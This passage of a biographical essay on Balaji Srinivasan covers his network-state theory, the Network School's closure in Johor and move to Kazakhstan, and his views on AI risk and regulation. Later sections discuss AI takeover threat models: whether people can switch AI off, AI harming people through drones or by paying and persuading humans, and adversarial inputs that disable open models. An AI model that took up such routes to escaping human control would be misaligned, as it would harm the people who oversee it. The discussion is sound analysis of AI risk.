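Reason, Tablet and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, received the book favorably. The libertarian case for its proposal is mostly about consent. Srinivasan writes that adults who are free to go skydiving should also be free to choose an unusual government, provided they can leave. Many such experiments would fail, as many startups do, but the failures would mainly affect volunteers. He contrasts a "51% democracy", in which a bare majority outvotes everyone else, with a "100% democracy", in which every resident has chosen to come and is free to leave.

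The economist Arnold Kling, in *Balaji-land*, compared the book's invented vocabulary to the fiction of Neal Stephenson and J. K. Rowling because both create the sense of an alternate universe. Gabriel Gatehouse, writing for the BBC, called the network state "Nietzschean", after the philosopher who admired exceptional individuals who make their own values. The label fits a community that a founder builds around a moral principle the outside world rejects. Lucas Ropek of Gizmodo called it "neocolonialist" in an article on the worst new trend of 2024. Wealthy newcomers can push up prices or change a town against its residents' wishes even if they buy land lawfully, as Srinivasan proposes, rather than seize it.

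Critics also point to Srinivasan's plan for San Francisco. Gil Duran reported in The New Republic in 2024 that under the plan, people loyal to the technology companies would wear gray T-shirts and have access to parts of the city that would exclude "blue" liberals. This is a more serious problem for the theory than the labels are, because San Francisco's liberals already live there and haven't opted in, so the defense based on consent doesn't apply.

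Vitalik Buterin, who had calculated the poor returns on 21's Bitcoin Computer, wrote the most useful review, *What do I think about network states?* (2022). He asked whether network states could live up to their "high promises" and whether it made sense to tie them to cryptocurrency. He liked much of the idea but worried that founders were too central, that network states might serve only the wealthy, that exit alone would not stabilize world politics, and that some harms cross borders.

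In *The Network State*, Srinivasan argues that a new society needs a founder who can make hard and unpopular decisions, and that power is easy to give away later but hard to gather. Members who dislike the result can leave and start their own society. He admits that this argument weakens when leaving is difficult. An employee who dislikes how Ford is run can work elsewhere, but almost nobody outside China can avoid Google entirely, so people might want a say in how Google is run. A network state looks more like Google in this respect. Someone whose home, savings, friends and work are all inside one community has a lot to lose by leaving, and may need a vote as well as the option to leave.

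One reply to the worry about wealth is in Srinivasan's 2013 talk, where he said that new products start as toys for the rich and get cheaper, as mobile phones did. But phones got cheaper because factories learned to make them in huge numbers, which can't be done with land. Buterin's last two worries are harder still to answer, because a person can escape a badly run city by moving to another community, but moving does not stop a war or a pandemic.

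### The Network School in Malaysia

In September 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School, with the declared aim of "bootstrapping a startup society capable of bootstrapping other startup societies". He put it in a hotel in Forest City, a development on an artificial island in the Malaysian state of Johor, about an hour from Singapore. Venis writes that Chinese and Malaysian firms had planned to spend $100 billion there on a city for 700,000 people, but that the project stalled after they had spent close to $5 billion.

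The school began as a 90-day pilot. *Booted from Malaysia, Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026) reports that around 100 people took part, while other accounts say 150. Srinivasan himself said 128, according to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. In early 2025 he expanded the pilot into a year-long program, and the school later had several hundred guests at a time.

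Prices started at about $1,500 a month, which covered a room, meals and a gym. Residents were mostly entrepreneurs, remote workers and people who made online content. They worked on their own projects and attended classes, technology workshops and hackathons (short contests in which teams build software). Some told The Straits Times that similar programs in Silicon Valley and the United Arab Emirates cost three to five times as much. Even so, $18,000 a year is more than most people in the world earn. Journalists had trouble getting in. Venis flew to Singapore hoping to visit, but his contact at the school refused his request.

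The school was an early, partial version of what the book describes. It had a recognized founder and a community that shared his enthusiasm for technology. But it had only one campus, and its residents rented rooms by the month instead of crowdfunding their own property.

### The closure

In July 2026 a video about the school that left its location vague drew attention on social media, where users alleged that Israelis had joined the program by entering Malaysia on other countries' passports. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and generally bars travelers on Israeli passports. By July 14 Johor was seeking an investigation.

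Immigration officials found no evidence that anyone had misused a passport. But on July 21 the Iskandar Puteri City Council revoked the school's business license, saying it had broken its license conditions and the rules on using the premises. The council also revoked the school's advertising license because the activities there did not match a license for office use. Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, backed the decision and said the school had to stop all activities from July 22.

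Malaysia's foreign minister said the country had ordered one dual American-Israeli citizen to leave. The US State Department summoned the Malaysian ambassador to explain. The order can be consistent with the immigration finding, since a dual citizen who enters on a genuine American passport has not misused it.

The licensing complaint may well have been correct, since a place where several hundred people sleep, eat and exercise is not an ordinary office. But Ang notes that the school had operated for almost two years without such trouble, and it lost its license about a week after the Israeli allegations reached the state government. The controversy very likely prompted officials to examine the license.

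CTech concluded, correctly, that would-be digital states still depend on the governments whose territory they occupy. In the book, Srinivasan planned to leave policing to the host country, but the host also decided who could cross the border to join and whether the community could use its building. A city council could close the school with an ordinary licensing decision, without any action by a national government. Recognition from another country would not have removed the council's authority over a hotel in Johor.

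The closure is weaker evidence against the rest of the theory. Srinivasan's design calls for many sites so that a community does not depend on one, and the school had not reached that stage. It did not close for lack of demand. The organization was also able to exit quickly. Srinivasan signed a memorandum with Kazakhstan on July 22, the day after the school lost its license. Exit was harder for residents, who had to leave their rooms at short notice and decide whether to follow the school to a country about 6,000 kilometers away.

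### Kazakhstan

The memorandum runs for five years and provides for a new campus and an annual Network State conference. Srinivasan promised a "haven for global techno-optimism" with faster visas. On July 27 he met Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov to discuss a "Network City" in the Burabai area of the Akmola Region, with later expansion to Alatau City. Private investors would pay for all of it, according to *Kazakhstan Advances Regional AI Ambitions Through New Technology Hub* (Birbayeva, 2026).

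The school opened first in the capital. Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026) reported that it officially launched on September 4 at the Alem.ai artificial intelligence center. The branch offers workspaces, courses, sports facilities, events and a separate program for families with children. In the long term, it may become a testing ground for communities that combine a digital economy with physical infrastructure. Astana Hub, a technology cluster that took part in the launch, listed Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, and the Astana International Financial Centre among the guests.

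Birbayeva (2026) reported in *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch* that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev met Srinivasan in early November and welcomed the launch. Tokayev also thanked him for investing in the Astana AI Film Festival. Neither this report nor Astana TV's gives the number of residents, and the city in Burabai is still a plan.

Srinivasan has much better political support in Kazakhstan than he had in Johor, though the school he moved there is no less dependent on its host. A president can protect a project from a city council, but he can also end it, and Kazakhstan's president faces few checks. Meduza's *Kazakhstan is no longer safe for anti-war Russians* (2026) describes a state that is becoming more authoritarian and increasingly prosecutes independent journalists. Officials reset the count of Tokayev's presidential terms in July, the same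 month Srinivasan signed the memorandum.

### Farcaster

In October 2026 Srinivasan took over Farcaster, a social network built on cryptocurrency technology. Investors had once valued it at $1 billion, but it never attracted many users beyond bots and a small circle of venture capitalists, according to Fortune (2026). In January its founders had arranged to sell it to another company, and one of them, Dan Romero, said he would return the $180 million they had raised.

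After Srinivasan took over Farcaster, users were banned. *The Network State* allows for this, since a network state begins as a social network with selective admission, and members can lose their accounts for bad behavior. But Srinivasan justifies such powers on the grounds that members accept the rules before they join. Farcaster's existing users had signed up under different owners, so the most he can say is that they were free to leave, which is at least much easier with a small social network than with a home.

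## How AI entered his commentary

Srinivasan used machine learning in his doctoral research, but AI became a main subject of his public commentary only in late 2023. He took his framework for it from *The Network State*, where he asks whether people believe the most powerful force in the world is God, the state or the network. He attributes the network's strength mostly to encryption. By 2023 he thought the answer might eventually be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

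In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. According to *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), much of the argument was about the dangers of superintelligent AI and whether OpenAI was moving too fast. Srinivasan posted about the dispute as it happened. A few weeks later he said OpenAI's staff had managed to act together because they all stood to gain from keeping an $80 billion company intact.

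He said this on December 11, 2023, in a two-hour interview with Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI. The transcript, Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, contains his most detailed arguments about AI risk and regulation.

### Regulation as control

Six weeks before the interview, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Anyone using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. Srinivasan, who had attacked the FDA for years, called this the beginning of a "software FDA". He said of the officials behind it, "They don't care about AI safety. What they care about is AI control."

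Srinivasan thought the government's record showed that it did not care about safety. He accused the US and Chinese governments of funding the research that produced the COVID-19 virus (a laboratory leak is possible but unproven) and noted that nobody had been punished. He also argued that fear of nuclear technology had led to so many safety rules that the United States kept its weapons but never got cheap power. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors and journalists, who are well organized and mostly belong to what he calls "blue America", so he expected them to demand protection in the name of safety.

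The high threshold did not reassure him, because the first income tax also applied only to the very rich. He thought the rules would fail anyway, since China and developers elsewhere would ignore them. He wanted India to let companies train models on any film, song or book, as it had once let its drug makers ignore Western patents.

Labenz replied, using Srinivasan's own example, that if the pandemic did start in a laboratory that was making viruses more dangerous, nobody would conclude that all eight billion people should get a kit for doing the same. Srinivasan agreed that one bad option doesn't make its opposite good, but he still considered asking the US government for help an extremely bad option. He had said earlier that if everyone has a powerful model, nobody has an advantage. That may be true of companies competing for customers, but it isn't true of pathogens, because releasing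 one is much easier than protecting everybody from it. Government incompetence is a reason to doubt that regulation will work, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

Later events have supported his predictions more than his account of motives. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so that threshold never became the licensing system Srinivasan feared. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported that the order cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It would have applied to Srinivasan, who is a citizen of Singapore. Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it had to shut both models down completely.

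The government soon relented, but Fortune (2026) judged that the order had already done damage. Customers, especially in Europe, had learned that they needed a fallback, and more American companies were talking about open-source models. This is close to what Srinivasan had predicted, but the order came from a Republican administration, not from blue America. The apparent trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, which is at least partly a safety concern, even if a total shutdown was a poor response.

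He also said in 2023 that Washington could not stop China's AI industry by restricting its access to chips. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees, saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed over three years of tightening controls. It might have narrowed faster without them.

### The off switch

In the interview, Labenz and Srinivasan disagreed most deeply about how independent AI will become. Labenz saw a significant chance that within five to ten years AI systems would need people so little that the systems' own behavior would drive history. Srinivasan expected massive economic disruption, but he thought that for a long time people would still be able to turn AI off.

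His main reason was that an AI, unlike a human, cannot reproduce for long without help from another species. It needs people to mine the ore, build the data centers and keep the power on. To do without them, it would need hundreds of millions of robots, which it would have to defend against attack. He also argued that a rogue program hiding on the internet would not last, because Apple, Google and Microsoft can each send a software update to a vast number of devices. Even bitcoin, the closest thing to an unstoppable program, runs only because a great many people keep it going.

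He then asked how an AI would physically hurt anyone, and saw only two ways it could: by controlling drones or by persuading people to act for it. Persuading people is hard because each has their own interests. With a leader and two followers there are 2³, or eight, combinations of who gains and who loses, and with *n* people there are 2ⁿ. The leader has to keep everyone content with the same combination, or some will defect. Drones don't defect, but he expected different owners to control them with different cryptographic keys, so no single AI could command them all.

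He also thought mathematics limits how far a superintelligence could plan ahead. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 days to the forecast, because it takes ten doublings to multiply an error by a thousand. This limit is real, but it applies to people too, so an AI could outcompete us just by planning somewhat better than we do.

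His most unusual argument was in favor of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers at the safety organization FAR AI had found a simple strategy that beat a superhuman Go program but would have lost easily to a good human player. People who have a model's weights can search systematically for inputs like this that make it fail. Srinivasan conjectured that this would always be possible, so people would always have "power words" to disable an open model. But he also said that developers could probably make models more robust, which would weaken this protection.

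The argument also conflicts with his point about software updates. An off switch is easiest to use when a few companies control every copy of a model. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and nobody can recall it.

Labenz's best objection was that people drove other species extinct mostly by taking their habitat, and rarely by hunting them down one at a time. AI could do something similar to us if it ran more and more of the economy and people became unnecessary to it. He pointed to chess, where the best players were first humans, then humans working with computers, and finally computers alone. Medicine seemed to be following, since in a recent Google DeepMind study of difficult diagnoses, the AI alone did better than doctors using it.

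Srinivasan answered that people losing their jobs is still the "normal world". About 40 percent of Americans worked in farming in 1900, he said, and others took up new occupations as farming declined. Yet when he restated Labenz's scenario, in which AIs do so much that more and more people become economically marginal, he said he thought something like it would happen. This is a large concession, because if AI systems earned most of the money, they could pay people to maintain the data centers, and each technician would have a good reason to keep turning up for work. Companies and armies already get thousands of people to cooperate this way. His upkeep argument shows that AI will need human labor for some time, but not that people will stay in charge.

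### The theses of 2025

In June 2025 Srinivasan posted eight short theses on AI, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Balaji on AI*. He expanded them later that year in an essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* (2025), where he sums up his position as "constrained AI" and names four constraints:

- economic: every request to a model costs money, and many models compete
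- mathematical: AI can't solve chaotic, turbulent or cryptographic equations
- practical: somebody has to prompt the AI and check what it produces
- physical: people have to observe the world and type in what they see

He admits in the essay that people may overcome these limits. One route, which he calls an open research problem, would be to combine the fast, statistical thinking of current models with the strict logic of ordinary software. In the June list he wrote that everything could change if AI learned to prompt, verify and replicate itself in the physical world. His theses are therefore best read as a description of AI in 2025. Some have aged much better than others.

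### Many gods or one

Srinivasan uses "polytheistic" AI to mean a world in which rival groups control many strong models. Its opposite, "monotheistic" AI, is a single all-powerful system, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment. Srinivasan thinks the fear of such a system owes much to the Abrahamic religions, in which one angry God can turn people into pillars of salt, and that Indians, who are used to many gods, find a world of many AIs more natural. This may explain why some people find the paperclip story plausible, but it is not evidence against the story.

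His evidence is that many companies' models have reached similar abilities, with no huge lead for any of them. He therefore expects a balance of power between groups of people and their AIs. (In the interview he imagined each civilization crowdfunding its own, much as a network state would crowdfund its land.)

Some changes in the market support his view. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024, and for about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers use it to switch between models, so the figure overstates the Chinese models' share of the whole market. But large companies are adopting these models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash as examples, The Record reported.

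But Axios reported the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. When Srinivasan said in June 2026 that open models were only a few months behind, he was comparing them with the closed models he knew about. He also said that open-weight developers "are distilling the closed models", meaning that they train on those models' answers, which they can't do with unreleased models.

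A small lead could also grow. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic told investors it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Days later, Anthropic said it had met that definition, based on what it expects from future models. So far, AI can be run in many places, but few groups can train a strong model from scratch. The largest successful training run to use scattered computers instead of a data center reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

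Even a true balance of power between AIs might not be safe. Srinivasan himself spoke of a "war of the gods", and such a conflict could harm people.

### Prompting, checking and "amplified intelligence"

In the essay, Srinivasan describes AI as working "middle-to-middle", not end to end. A person has to say what is wanted and check the result, while AI speeds up the part in between. Suppose a job takes one hour to specify, eight to do and one to check. Even an AI that did its part instantly could only cut the total from ten hours to two. If the AI's work is unfamiliar and takes three hours to check instead of one, the total is four. As the AI gets faster, prompting and checking take up a larger share of the time.

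This is a useful way to think about AI at work, and it also explains his claim that AI is better at images than at text or code. People can see at a glance that a picture or web page looks wrong, but checking a long program takes patient reading.

He concludes that AI is "amplified intelligence": the smarter the user, the smarter the AI. It lets people do passable, though often unpolished, work in fields they don't know. He also writes that AI takes the job of the previous AI rather than yours, as when the image generator Midjourney displaced Stable Diffusion. That is fair once a company uses AI for a task, but it leaves out whoever did the task before the first AI.

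The Remote Labor Index is a good test because it gives AI agents whole freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects, so Srinivasan's description was accurate when he wrote it. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A client checking for good results would have gone through about 40 projects to find each one in 2025, and would now go through two or three. The agents work from a fixed brief, so the improvement came from better AI, not smarter users.

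Machines have also taken over much of the checking in mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines and that Claude later cut it to 76,000. At one line a second, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to read the first version. People still have to check that the theorem's statement means what they think it means, but this takes far less work.

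Most work has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. No program can confirm that a legal strategy is wise or a news report is true. Nearly three-fifths of the freelance projects still fall short. Srinivasan was right that checking would become a bottleneck, but he underestimated how quickly AI would reduce it in fields with clear rules.

He developed the idea in 2026 on the podcast of his former firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In February the podcast rebroadcast *Balaji & Benedict Evans* (2026), his conversation with the technology analyst Benedict Evans about AI's limits and the politics of disruption. In April he argued that AI makes things cheaper to create and more expensive to verify, so companies will retreat into "trusted tribes" of people who already know each other. The firm's summary, *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026), also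 lists his view that physical tasks are easier to automate than digital ones. In 2023 he had argued almost the opposite, citing the difficulty of acting in the physical world as one of the main reasons not to fear AI.

### Cryptography as a limit on AI

Another April episode, *Prove Correct, Not Just Go Direct* (2026), covered cryptography, his proposed remedy for fakes. He wrote in the essay that "crypto is roughly what AI can't do". A person signs a message digitally with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging it without the private key would take an impractical amount of computing. An AI that can imitate someone's face and voice therefore still can't forge their signature, and it can't invent a bitcoin balance.

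In a February 2026 post, he extended the argument to robots. *‘Not Your Keys, Not Your Bots’* (2026), from Bitcoin.com, reports that he suggested private keys may determine who stays in control of advanced AI. The phrase adapts an old bitcoin slogan about keeping your own coins.

A signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed a certain file, though a blockchain can also show roughly when. A person can sign a fake photograph as easily as a real one. Keys also don't constrain an AI that has them, and an AI agent needs some keys to pay bills or operate machinery for its owner.

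In the essay he also says that AI "provably" can't solve cryptographic equations, but nobody has proved this. The security of these systems rests on problems that experts have tried and failed to solve quickly, and people have recently begun using AI to look for solutions. On December 2, 2026, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, called for a rapid transition.

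Experts have seen no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). Srinivasan's claim that AI can't break cryptography therefore holds for now, but only for cryptography that nobody has yet learned to break. This makes cryptography an unreliable way to control AI in the long term, especially on blockchains, whose users have to agree on an upgrade before they can replace a weak signature scheme.

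The discoveries also bear on his case for many rival models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thinks some of AI's new abilities could have had terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models had not had a large lead. The lead gave them time to warn the government before others found the same weaknesses. With many equally strong models, whoever found the weaknesses first might not have warned anyone.

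Srinivasan is a longtime cryptocurrency investor, so he also has a financial interest in this argument. In its summaries, a16z calls him an angel investor but does not name any AI companies he has backed.

### The talk of June 2026

His latest full statement on AI is a talk at the SuperAI conference on June 17, 2026. *Personal, Private, Programmable* (Srinivasan, 2026) proposes that people keep their files on their own computers, search and edit them with a local open-weight model, and use private keys to exchange encrypted copies with people they trust. A community-owned server or a blockchain would replace the big cloud companies.

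Part of the attraction is convenience, since a model that reads years of a person's notes can find connections the person has forgotten. But Srinivasan's main argument was about security. He predicted that open-weight models would eventually match Mythos, and that AI would then break into nearly everything it could in the cloud. An attacker has to succeed only once to steal a great deal of data. He also expected spam and fakes to make messages from strangers worthless, which would create many jobs in verification and notarization.

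He also predicted a wave of attacks on blockchains, but thought they would emerge as the only trustworthy public systems because the money stored on them is a permanent reward for finding flaws. In early November thieves took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest crypto theft so far, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz does not say whether AI played a part, and Binance is a company, not a blockchain. The theft therefore only loosely supports the first half of the prediction, and the second half will take years to test.

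The talk did not cover export controls on frontier models or the growing calls to pause AI development. In his 2023 interview, he said the "pause AI people" were one step away from violent extremism, but offered no evidence.
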